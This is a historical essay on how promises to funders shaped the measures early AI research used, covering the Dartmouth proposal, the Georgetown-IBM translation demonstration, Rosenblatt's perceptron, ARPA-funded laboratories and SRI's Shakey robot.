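# How promises made to funders shaped what early AI research chose to measure

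## Who paid for early AI and what they were promised

Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence for, became a research field under that name in the mid-1950s. Its first researchers worked in universities, in the laboratories of companies such as IBM and Bell Telephone, and at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Computers were expensive and the field had almost nothing to sell, so the work depended on outside money. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most of that money in the United States came from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research. Private foundations helped at the start. In Britain, the main source was the government's research councils.

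To get the money, researchers told funders that the work would produce machines that translated Russian, understood speech or moved about a room unaided. A promise here means any statement to a funder about what the work will achieve, whether in a proposal, contract or prospectus or at a press event. Researchers and funders also needed a measure, meaning whatever people use to decide whether the work is succeeding, from an audience's impression to an error rate.

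*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), briefly gives a familiar account in which measures came late, as a remedy for broken promises. Early researchers promised translation or object recognition within months or years and came nowhere near it. Officials at the Defense Department's research agency (ARPA from 1958, DARPA from 1972) then could not tell whether the field had made progress, and in the late 1980s the agency settled on shared data and scoring on unseen examples. This account fits some cases much better than others. It hardly fits the field's founding document, which made a very large promise but included no measure for it.

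### The Dartmouth proposal

In February 1955 John McCarthy, a young assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a summer seminar on thinking machines. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation had already paid for a 100-ton mechanical calculator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and for Norbert Wiener's work on feedback in machines and bodies. Grace Solomonoff used the foundation's file and the participants' notes to reconstruct what happened next in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. In June McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, who was very unsure that it would fund anything so visionary. They went ahead with a proposal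 anyway, co-signed by Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM.

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked for $13,500 to bring ten people together for two months. The money would cover $1,200 each for six academics, $700 each for two graduate students, and fares, rent, a secretary and contingencies, although the printed items add up to only $13,000. They expected IBM and Bell to pay their own staff.

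In return they offered the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They also forecast that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

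The Dartmouth proposal did not explain how anyone would recognise a significant advance. It named no program that had to run by August and no set of problems that a machine had to solve. It did include tests for machines. One of its seven topics concerns "well-defined" problems, those for which a mechanical check can tell whether a proposed answer is valid, and Minsky's plan starts from machines that learn when someone gives them a criterion of success or failure. But the proposal set no such criteria for the summer's work. Rochester, who wanted to write a program that showed originality, thought it too early to predict what stage his work would have reached by the summer or how he would define the immediate problem.

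One sentence does look like a test, and writers often quote it as part of the proposal, but McCarthy almost certainly wrote it after the foundation had paid. It describes the AI problem as making a machine act in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The sentence appears on a mailing list of people who "participated in or visited" the summer project, and Solomonoff remarks that Ray Solomonoff's copy of the proposal lacks it.

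On 30 November 1955, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. He wrote that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly", which suggested "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach". Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the foundation's natural sciences programme, was also lukewarm and left the decision to Morison. The foundation thus responded to an untestable promise by offering less money, and Morison does not ask for a test in the passage that the archive prints.

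The workshop ran for about eight weeks from 18 June 1956. Most people stayed for a few days or a couple of weeks, and between three and eight attended on a typical day. In May McCarthy had told Morison that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations, though this could change once everyone met. By 7 August he was asking people whether chess might serve as a common problem. Shannon doubted its relevance, Minsky wanted geometry, Rochester preferred exercises from a probability textbook, and no group project followed. If they had agreed on chess, they would also have had a common measure, since chess programs win or lose.

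The foundation got little back. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that "there was no report on the summer". In November 1956 he sent Morison, a director of medical research, a paper by Ray Solomonoff, a participant who had spent the summer on a machine that learns from examples. Morison replied that he was pleased to see ideas from the seminar "worked out so fully". His response to this one participant's paper is the closest thing to an evaluation in the surviving correspondence.

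McCarthy's explanations of why the summer fell short do not quite agree. In 1987 he blamed timing, because the money arrived in December, when people already had summer plans, and he doubted that the group had spent all of the $7,500. Nearly two decades later, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, he listed a shortage of money among the causes but said the main one was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". A shortage is hard to reconcile with unspent funds, and in 1987 he also misremembered the request as $15,000. The attendance notes and the failed search for a common problem support his explanation about agendas.

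### What the other funders wanted

The foundation never again put as much into computing. The military and other government agencies took over, and much of their early money went to translating Russian by computer. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to a 1966 review, gives a total of $19.8 million for translation research up to 1965. Each agency decided for itself what to count as translation research, so the figures are estimates. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960) records what the agencies hoped for when they explained to Congress why they were paying.

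| Agency | Spending to 1965 | What it hoped to get |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $9.6 million | Foreign technical literature without the usual delay of five to eight months |
| NSF | $6.6 million | Research of scientific merit and better access to scientific information |
| Army | $1.3 million | Help with intelligence and scientific problems, and a new use for its computers |
| CIA | $1.3 million | A usable product, soon |
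| Navy | $1.0 million | New theories and techniques, and faster reading of foreign documents |

The CIA wanted machine translation because human translators could not keep up with Soviet scientific publishing. It came to about 780 million words a year, of which American translators handled about 53 million. A translator managed at most 2,600 words a day, while a computer could print 3,000 to 50,000 an hour. In exchange for that speed, the agency would accept output "far short of a perfect translation". Its director, Allen Dulles, had written to the NSF that "leaders in electronic research" assured him that unsolved technical problems need not delay a machine once the linguistic work had begun. The NSF's director, by contrast, told Congress that translation was extremely difficult and would take years of intensive research. Both agencies funded the same project at Georgetown University in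 Washington. An intelligence analyst who could get by with rough English would call such a project a success long before a linguist would.

Congress created the Office of Naval Research in August 1946 as the first permanent US military agency for funding civilian science in peacetime, according to the agency's *Records Overview for Researchers*. It funded basic research in fields of naval interest. Physics Today's *Basic Research in the Office of Naval Research* reports that by the early 1950s the agency ran more than 1,200 research programmes under contract in over 200 university and industrial laboratories. Part of its mathematics budget went to computers.

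ARPA joined in 1962, when it opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider wanted computers that people could work with directly, in conversation, as an aid to thinking and military command. IPTO became the main American funder of AI, and in the 1960s it required little testing from its laboratories.

Britain's Science Research Council, founded in 1965, gave grants to universities on the advice of panels of scientists. It hoped for good research and trained graduates more than for any particular machine. Before 1965, American money funded some British work. The Cambridge Language Research Unit, a small group that studied machine translation, received about $101,000 in NSF grants between 1957 and 1960, and nearly two-thirds of that came from the US Air Force.

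### Grants, contracts and four kinds of measure

A grant supports work on a subject. The recipient accounts for the money and usually writes a report, but may follow the research where it leads. A contract with deliverables names things the recipient must hand over, such as a program, a machine or a set of test results, often by a set date, and the sponsor can stop paying if they do not arrive. Deliverables therefore require at least a crude measure, because somebody has to decide whether each one has arrived and works.

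The name of a funding arrangement is a poor guide to how much freedom it gave researchers. The Navy funded research through contracts, but *Research in Human Relations and Training* (1950) describes them as "in the nature of agreements" that left scientists free to explore, teach and publish. Conditions at RAND could be looser still. Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, told the historian Arthur Norberg in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) that on his first day the head of the mathematics division said, "I have just bought all your time for the year", then gave it straight back and told him to go and do something interesting. ARPA used contracts throughout, but their terms changed a great deal between the 1960s and the 1980s.

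Several kinds of measure recur in these arrangements. A *demonstration* shows a system working on inputs its builders chose. In January 1954, Georgetown and IBM showed a computer translating Russian into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of syntax. A *specification* is a list of target figures that the parties agree on before the work starts. For example, ARPA's 1971 plan for speech understanding called for a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning in fewer than one sentence in ten. A *milestone* ties a target to a date, such as having a vehicle follow an empty road at a given speed by the end of a given year.

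A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. A program is scored on the share of digits it names correctly, and the best programs now reach about 99.87 per cent. The score supports conclusions about new images only if the developers kept the test images out of training and those images are a large enough random sample of the kind in question. None of the other three kinds of measure has such explicit conditions, which is much of the reason funders and scientists came to trust benchmarks.

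### How to trace a funder's influence

A funder can influence what researchers measure without anyone saying so, so the evidence comes from comparing documents from different stages of the same project. The proposal shows what the researchers offered, and the contract or award letter shows what the funder accepted, cut or added. Progress reports show which results the researchers thought the funder wanted to see, and published papers show which results they chose to share with colleagues. If a test appears first in the contract and later in the papers, the funder probably introduced it, but if the laboratory's papers used the test before the contract existed, the funder at most adopted it.

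Few projects have left all four. The Dartmouth proposal survives, and copies of the 17-page typescript are at Dartmouth and Stanford, according to an editor's note to the reprint of McCarthy and colleagues. The Rockefeller Archive Center holds Morison's letter, but nobody wrote a progress report. Large government programmes left more records, including agency files, congressional hearings, reviews and tables of grants. But officials who testify to Congress have budgets to defend, and participants interviewed decades later forget figures, as McCarthy did.

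The agency named on a grant can also be misleading. Between 1956 and 1958 Georgetown received three NSF grants worth a total of $411,600, but $305,000 of that was CIA money that the NSF passed on. Someone who read only the grant titles would look for the influence of the NSF, which cared about scientific merit, and could overlook that of the CIA, which wanted a usable product.

Even complete files need questions put to them, and three do most of the work.

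If a laboratory already had a way of scoring its programs when it wrote its proposal, it did not adopt that score because of what it promised the funder.

A budget cut, a new director or a new law that changes a funder's terms comes close to an experiment. If the tests change within a year or two while the researchers and the problem stay the same, the new terms are the likely cause.

Whether the researchers would have chosen the measure anyway is the hardest question to answer, because it concerns something that did not happen. The best evidence comes from groups that worked on the same problem at the same time with different funding.

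The promise made to fund the Dartmouth workshop did not lead to a measure. The foundation halved the money and shortened the term, and the participants continued the work they were already doing. Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon, who spent only a few days there, presented the most careful comparison of the summer. They compared the output of the Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems in logic, with records of students who manipulated the same kind of symbols by rule. Funders probably did not shape this test, since Newell thought of himself as a psychologist and RAND had told him to do as he liked.

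## Demonstrations staged to attract money

The Dartmouth organisers sought funding without giving a demonstration. A year and a half earlier, on 7 January 1954, Léon Dostert, head of the language institute at Georgetown University, and IBM had demonstrated their Russian-English translation program to scientists, government specialists and reporters. Dostert hoped, among other things, to win money for research. The demonstration convinced many people that machine translation worked, but Dostert's team had chosen the sentences that the program translated.

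### The Georgetown-IBM translation

Dostert had interpreted for Eisenhower during the war and organised simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. The historian John Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert went to the first conference on the subject, at MIT in June 1952, as a sceptic and left convinced. A Defense Department official told the meeting that his department and probably other agencies would pay for projects. Dostert had little patience with theory and wanted "an actual experiment, limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications". He took the idea to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM and an old friend. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, wrote the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them for the company's new 701 computer.

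At IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards in Latin letters, and a printer produced the English translations. IBM counted more than sixty sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", but a dozen or more dealt with politics, law, military affairs and other general subjects. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints reports from the New York Times and the Christian Science Monitor. Both mention the general sentences, and the Monitor adds that Georgetown's linguists submitted them.

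Reporters mostly published figures for speed, and the figures did not agree. The Monitor gave two and a half lines a second, while Newsweek described nine seconds of silence from the machine over one sentence. Chemical and Engineering News' *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954) reported a sentence every six or seven seconds. An error rate would have meant little, because the 250 dictionary entries were exactly those required to translate the chosen sentences.

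### One sentence through the rules

Each dictionary entry had a Russian word, stem or ending, one or two English equivalents, and up to three number codes. The first code picked one of the six rules. The other two were flags that had an effect only when a rule on a neighbouring entry searched for them. The table shows how the program processed one of the reporters' favourite sentences, *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*.

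| Dictionary entry | English choices | What the rule looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Nothing | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal, or angle | Flag 221 or 222 on the next entry; finds 222 on "-a" | angle |
| -a | of, or nothing | Flag 23 on the entry before; finds none | "of", placed before "angle" |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Nothing | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation, or the relation | Flag 25 on the following word; finds it on the ending "-i" | the relation |
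| -yem | by, or nothing | Flag 23 before; finds none | "by", placed before "the relation" |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of, or nothing | For "-i", flag 23 before; finds none | of length |
| dug- and -yi | arc; of, or nothing | For "-yi", flag 23 before; finds none | of arc |
| k | to, or for | Flag 221 or 222 on the next entry; finds 221 on "radyius-" | to |
| radyius- | radius | Nothing | radius |
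| -u | to, or nothing | Flag 23 before; finds it on "k" | nothing |

The printer produced: "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The program computed this output rather than looking up a stored sentence, but several of the codes only make sense if Garvin already knew what the answer had to be. Russian has no word for "the", and deciding where English needs one is hard for any translation program. Garvin stored "relation" and "the relation" as competing translations, then used a flag in the next word to make the program choose the longer one. The flag on "radyius-" makes the program translate the word before it as "to". The dictionary contains the verb whole, as "is determined", so the program never had to analyse a Russian verb.

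Newspapers made much of the choice between "coal" and "angle". Russian has separate words for these, and the forms in the demonstration, *uglya* and *ugla*, are spelled differently. Garvin cut both down to the stem *ugl-*, which created an ambiguity that the ending then resolved. A dictionary of whole words would not have had the problem.

Other sentences show more plainly how the program was fitted to its examples. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things, and the program chose between these two by checking a flag on the preceding word. "Vladimir" was flagged for "appears" because one of the sentences had him appearing for work late in the morning. "Law", "understanding" and "compounds" were flagged for "constitutes". In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the grammatical subject is "science", but the program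 used the flag on "compounds" because that word came just before the verb. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". The same coding would have produced "appears" in a sentence describing Vladimir as an important factor in some decision.

### What the sentences left out

Michael Zarechnak, a member of the later Georgetown group, noted that the sentences included no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and that nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Garvin admitted that the rules checked only adjacent items and could reverse the order of only two of them, and that no word had more than two translations. The system either dropped a Russian case ending, which can correspond to several English prepositions, or translated it as one preposition that Garvin had picked because it seemed the most frequent.

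Dostert acknowledged that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he called the system a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. But in the same statement he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be converting meaning between several languages in important fields. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd promised a special translating machine on a similar schedule.

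Dostert also told reporters that a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Since six rules had covered 250 entries, he was assuming that the vocabulary could grow eighty-fold while the rules grew about seventeen-fold. The demonstration provided no evidence for that ratio. Garvin had kept the rules few by putting the decisions into the dictionary, one entry at a time, and that work would grow with each added word and the words that might appear beside it. Nothing like the promised systems existed by 1959.

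### How the money arrived

Hutchins thinks attracting funds was probably Dostert's more important aim, and several commentators thought so too, some as early as 1955. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, notes that Georgetown had no official support until June 1956, nearly two and a half years after the demonstration, when it received the first of the NSF grants that carried CIA money. Georgetown received nearly $1.5 million more after those early grants.

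In his longer study Hutchins describes the CIA funds as the immediate result of the demonstration, which is hard to reconcile with that delay. Dostert's connections also helped, since he had worked for the CIA's wartime predecessor and was a good friend of Allen Dulles, the agency's director. So did Soviet work on translation. Dimitrij Panov, a Soviet institute director, visited IBM in New York early in 1954 and apparently saw a demonstration. By early 1956 his colleagues in Moscow had a prototype that translated English into Russian, and at the time the NSF's grant looked like a response to their work. The demonstration may therefore have attracted American money partly by encouraging Soviet research.

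Dostert used the money to assemble more than twenty researchers. They studied the coding of the 1954 system, which had persuaded the public and some officials, and after a few months decided not to continue with it. By January 1957 four groups were trying different methods, in what Dostert called free competition. The 1954 system's small size was not the main trouble. The Moscow prototype was also small, with 952 English words, but its dictionary marked words as nouns, verbs or adjectives and kept the grammar separate, and its builders could extend it to new subjects.

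The publicity also helped Dostert's competitors. Research began or expanded at MIT, the University of Washington, Birkbeck College in London and elsewhere. Hutchins judges that sponsors in the following years were more generous and less questioning than they should have been.

### The rivals' objections and Georgetown's answer

Those competitors had scorned the event. They disliked hearing about research from newspapers and the fuss over a plainly unfinished system. Their most serious charge was that the computer had not translated anything, because it could only have produced such sentences by retrieving them whole from its memory.

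Members of the Georgetown group replied that the program ran and that it generated the English using rules drawn from linguistic analysis. Garvin added that it could translate any sentence within its narrow specification if the dictionary contained the words, and that it dealt with two real problems of translation, choosing words and ordering them.

Hutchins finds each side partly right. The defence holds for the chemistry sentences, which follow a few patterns in which someone prepares, obtains or produces one substance from another, sometimes by a named method. With more entries, the program could have handled many more sentences of that form. The general sentences relied on codes made for the demonstration, which no one could have extended. Newspapers quoted these sentences most, because readers could judge whether the English sounded right. IBM's press release had singled out three of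 them. The public therefore judged the system by the part that could not be extended.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Four years later the US Navy held a similar event for a machine that learned. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had designed the perceptron, an early neural network. His group later built a version called the Mark I, which had 400 light sensors wired at random to 512 "association" units. These fed eight output units through adjustable connections. When an output unit was wrongly off, the learning procedure strengthened its active connections, and when the unit was wrongly on, the procedure weakened them. It changed nothing after a right answer.

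Unlike at Georgetown, the funding came before the publicity. Rosenblatt had Navy money from July 1957, according to kube-dojo's *Chapter 14*, an online history. The Office of Naval Research held its press conference in Washington a year later, on 7 July 1958. Marshall Yovits, the official responsible for the grant, later discussed the publicity with Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of those involved. Yovits said that a government agency needs public support to continue, and that "if you do something good, you should publicise it". The funder was also making a promise, to the public and the politicians who supplied its budget.

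The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704 computer. The simulation received 100 squares, each on the left or right of a field, and classified 97 correctly by side. Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after 30 or 40 squares.

Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the machine had learned something, but the task suited it unusually well. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that a perceptron of this kind classified pictures by how far they overlapped on its sensors, regardless of their shape. Squares on the left tend to light the same sensors, and squares on the right light different ones. The machine would have failed to separate squares from triangles of about the same size placed at random on either side. People find both tasks easy, so an audience could not have known which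 was harder for the machine.

The promises went far beyond telling left from right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told the paper that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He also said that handwriting and spoken commands were within reach, and that translating speech was only one difficult step further. When The New Yorker asked what the machine could not do, he named love, hope and despair.

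Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, a book about Rosenblatt and his invention, write that it is not clear who oversold the perceptron. They describe Rosenblatt as its main promoter and fundraiser, with a taste for speculation about future machines. Rosenblatt blamed the newspapers, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". One headline, in Oklahoma, had announced a Frankenstein monster.

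Rosenblatt was much more careful in his technical work. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) gives the Mark I's scores as 99.8 per cent for telling squares from circles, 100 per cent for squares from diamonds, and 100 per cent for the letters X and E after 20 training examples. Such scores are better evidence than a newspaper's impression because they are tied to specific tasks and can be repeated. But the builders still chose the tasks, and such results depend heavily on where the shapes fall on the sensors.

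In 1958 Rosenblatt acknowledged that the perceptron did not recognise similarity of shape. His 1962 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, distinguished "pure generalization", such as recognising a square in a part of the field where the machine had never seen one, from the weaker kind that simple perceptrons could manage. It listed fifteen unsolved problems, two of which he called the "most baffling impediments": separating a figure from its background, and recognising relations such as one object being inside another. He had also proved that if any setting of the connections solves a task, his learning procedure will find one after finitely many corrections. The proof did not show which tasks have such a setting, and critics focused on this gap.

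### The dispute with Minsky and Papert

The chief critic was Marvin Minsky, one of the four signatories of the Dartmouth proposal and a former schoolmate of Rosenblatt's in the Bronx. He had worked on neural networks himself before moving to symbolic AI, which builds intelligence out of rules for manipulating symbols. In 1961 he wrote that randomly wired networks could probably never recognise the class of figures that have two separate parts. From 1963 he and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just arrived at MIT, worked on turning such intuitions into proofs. Their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, analysed tasks including connectedness (whether a figure is all one piece) and parity (whether the number of lit points is odd or even). A conventional computer, working step by step, does both easily.

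*Perceptrons* measured neural networks mathematically rather than by demonstration. Minsky and Papert, who opposed the approach, chose the tasks and showed how a machine's size would have to grow to solve them. They wanted to find out what the machines could not do partly because of their rivals' promises and the money at stake. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines". Papert wrote in 1988 that the two had acted partly because funds and energy were being wasted on misleading attempts at practical applications, and he admitted to "some hostility".

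The publicity of 1958 made that work easier to justify. Yovits recalled that many people at MIT thought Rosenblatt mainly wanted press coverage, and that they disparaged both his work and the Navy's support for it. Charles Rosen, who ran a neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute, suspected that Minsky resented an upstart's fame in a field Minsky had abandoned. The complaint about publicity still appeared in print in 1979, when Pamela McCorduck's history of AI quoted an unnamed scientist who called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream". Olazaran objects that accounts blaming the reaction on exaggeration leave out how openly Rosenblatt discussed the limits.

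By the early 1960s, supporters and critics of the perceptron agreed on much of what a simple one could not do. They disagreed about networks with several layers of adjustable connections, which nobody then knew how to train well. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" was that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile. David Block, Rosenblatt's colleague, replied in 1970 that the potential of such networks was mostly unexplored. Block turned out to be right when researchers found workable training methods in the 1980s.

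Olazaran argues that neural networks lost out because of the rise of symbolic AI, with ARPA's support and better digital computers. He starts from a theory of science in which technical merit cannot explain how a dispute ends, so his explanation should be given somewhat less weight. His own evidence shows that technical trouble mattered. Rosen's group ran out of money in 1966 and turned to robots, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University shifted to using its methods in antennas and telephone equipment. Both groups had failed to train layered networks, and neither had been the subject of the Navy's announcement.

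Publicity alone cannot explain why Rosenblatt lost his funding. In 1970, Life magazine ran an article on Shakey, the robot that Rosen's group built after giving up neural networks. The article quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and Rosen thought much of the article was rubbish, but Olazaran believes the attention helped the group's funding.

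Marvin Denicoff, who managed Navy research grants in the 1960s, gave a plainer reason for Rosenblatt's difficulties. The Navy could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. Denicoff said Rosenblatt never attracted ARPA's money because he "wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical applications. Newspapers had reported promises of machines that could talk and see, but potential funders saw Rosenblatt's proposals as traditional science.

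### Why an audience misjudges difficulty

A person who can translate a sentence about angles and arcs can usually translate one about circles, and a child who can tell left from right can usually tell a square from a triangle. Audiences wrongly expected the same of machines. To judge the demonstrations, they would have had to know how much of each translation Garvin had written into the 1954 program's dictionary beforehand, and which tasks the perceptron's wiring made easy. Neither demonstration included that information, and the people who had it were seeking funding.

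IBM's press release gave one hint of the difficulty, stating that handling even a small segment of two languages took two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. Few reporters repeated this, and those who read it could have taken it as a tribute to the machine. With no record of the difficulty, the fluent English became a standard, and the 1966 ALPAC report, a review for the agencies that paid for translation research, judged later systems against the 1954 output.

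Audiences could have protected themselves by choosing the sentences to be translated, and spectators tried this in September 1961 at an international conference in Teddington, near London. Ariadne Lukjanow, who had led one of the four Georgetown groups and then left to found a company, presented a system that produced excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda*. Members of the audience asked to see it translate other Russian texts, but the demonstrators refused every request. Hutchins regards this as perhaps the only clear case of deception among the demonstrations of those years, and one that Georgetown had not sanctioned.

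## What laboratories measured when ARPA asked for little

Dostert and the Navy held press events because they needed money or public support. The best-known AI laboratories of the 1960s needed publicity less. From 1962, ARPA's IPTO paid for years of work at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie, where Newell and Simon worked. MIT received about $2.2 million in 1963 for Project MAC, a computing laboratory that included Minsky's AI group. McCarthy had just moved to Stanford, and ARPA gave him money for six people that June. Ten years later his laboratory had 128 members, and ARPA supported about two-thirds of them at least in part.

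The laboratories IPTO funded are the best counterexample to the idea that funders determined what researchers measured, because IPTO asked for so little in return. A sponsor who demands no particular result presumably leaves researchers free to measure what they like, or nothing.

### Patient money

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing. The senior and emeritus professors among them gave similar accounts of the years before benchmarks. One recalled "patient money" from DARPA, which required no deliverables and no statement of work. Researchers built small demonstrations, which two interviewees called "toy" systems, and colleagues judged them by eye. The professor who recalled patient money described the standard as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

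Another interviewee remembered conferences where "everybody knew each other". A claim to be first is easy to check in a field that small. The same person said that when the field grew, "nobody owned the first evers anymore".

These are memories of events decades old, from perhaps half a dozen people in one branch of AI, without exact dates. Newell's account supports them, though for an earlier period and another branch. He told Norberg that funding in the 1950s was "just a zero issue". RAND paid $800 a month for a teletype line to his flat in Pittsburgh, and it never occurred to him to worry about the bill. He did not remember ARPA's arrival in 1962 as a turning point, partly because money was already easy to get. He described the steps from the Logic Theorist onwards as "internally, technically driven".

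Newell's recollections also suggest that the laboratories sometimes influenced the funder. IPTO's programme for 1962 included an area called "heuristic programming". Newell was almost sure that the label came from his business school at Carnegie, where it had meant applying AI methods to management problems.

### Puzzles, proofs and chess

The laboratories did measure their work. Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, used the Dartmouth proposal's notion of a well-defined problem as one with a clear test for the answer. In chess the test is checkmate, and in calculus anyone can differentiate a proposed integral to see whether it gives the original expression.

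Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw had worked in this way before ARPA existed. In 1956 their Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, worked on puzzles such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Other researchers wrote programs for checkers, chess and geometry proofs. Some researchers compared a program with a person. Life magazine's 1970 article on the robot Shakey, which the website Cyberneticzoo reprints in *1967 – "Shakey"*, describes a program that used a banker's criteria for choosing shares and picked the same share as the banker in 21 of 25 cases.

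Small artificial worlds made checking just as easy. Raphael gave the example of a robot at position A in a room with an open window at position B. The programmers wrote down six axioms, and the program had to prove that a state of the world exists in which the window is closed. The proof contained the plan: start at A, go to B, shut the window. The program needed one of the six axioms just to establish that an open window stays open while the robot moves.

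In a larger world, the programmers would have needed such an axiom for every property that an action leaves unchanged. As with Garvin's dictionary codes at Georgetown, the hand work grew with the size of the problem, so a success in the small room was weak evidence that the program would work in a larger one. The check established that the program had solved this problem, but nobody had to record how the programmers had chosen it or how many others they had failed to solve.

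### The forecasts of 1958

Simon and Newell did once commit themselves to tests with a deadline. Simon presented their four predictions for the next ten years in a speech to operations researchers in November 1957, and they published them in the journal Operations Research in 1958.

| Prediction | By 1968 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | MIT's Mac Hack played at the level of a club amateur | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
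| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Programs had mostly proved theorems that people already knew | In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, which had been open since the 1930s |
| Critics will find real aesthetic value in a computer's music | Computers had composed pieces, without winning over the critics | Critics still disagreed, with no agreed way to settle the matter |
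| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | A minority of psychologists worked this way | Computer models spread, but most theories stayed verbal |

Of Simon and Newell's forecasts, only the one about chess had a scoring rule that both sides would accept, and it came true 29 years late. Simon and Newell had not named anyone to judge what counted as "important" or as having "aesthetic value."

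The two men had made these forecasts to fellow researchers, and ARPA continued to fund Carnegie after the ten years were up. A stricter sponsor could have turned them into milestones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, as evidence that the field's expectations had exceeded its results.

Other researchers were already adjusting the timetable. In 1964 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, listed tasks that intelligent machines might perform. It rated championship chess as intermediate in difficulty and left composing music and conceiving physical theories to "later generation" machines.

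### Shakey

That list opened SRI's proposal for the robot later known as Shakey. SRI had to write proposals for particular projects, so it left a better record of what it offered than the university laboratories did. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, Charles Rosen had the idea for the robot in November 1963, before his group's money for neural networks ran out. Five months later SRI sent the Pentagon's research office a plan by Rosen's colleague Nils Nilsson.

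Nilsson (1964), in *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)*, placed "tank-like patrol vehicles" that would gather information in hostile surroundings in the same intermediate group as chess. He offered three years of research ending in a demonstration of intelligent behaviour. Early in the work, the researchers would decide "the exact nature of the experiments", which he expected to involve a small motorised vehicle. He put off choosing a large-scale application to a second phase, whose length he could not estimate. SRI listed six tasks and a schedule, so this money would not have been quite as free as the professors remembered, but SRI kept the choice of what would count as success.

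In December 1965 SRI sent a proposal to the Air Force, which was to manage the contract for ARPA. Its summary, which Cyberneticzoo reprints, is nearly the same as the 1964 version, but the machines now perform "reconnaissance missions" instead of "tasks" people think require intelligence. SRI's stated long-range goal became to develop automata that could gather, process and transmit information in a hostile environment between 1970 and 1980. The Air Force issued its request on 14 December, and SRI replied on 22 December with a text whose drafts went back to January. The researchers had evidently designed the project first and fitted the military purpose to it.

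Work on Shakey began in March 1966, according to SRI. The Robot Report gives ARPA's contribution as $750,000. The Air Force, NASA and the Army Research Office managed successive contracts. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints parts of the project's reports. The first, from 1966, gives the objective as an automaton that could "function independently in realistic environments" and lists the team's ground rules. One was to do no extensive research on recognising visual patterns, because the team considered existing methods good enough for the control problems it wanted to study. This was a sensible way to isolate a research problem, but it set aside research on an ability that a reconnaissance machine would need.

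The team then built surroundings that existing methods could handle. The objects were boxes and wedges painted plain red, grey or white. The researchers had switched from black to red because the range-finder needed some reflected light. Pale walls and regularly spaced ceiling lights removed most shadows, the floor tiles had no visible markings, and a dark strip marked the foot of each wall. The project report called this environment "real, but contrived".

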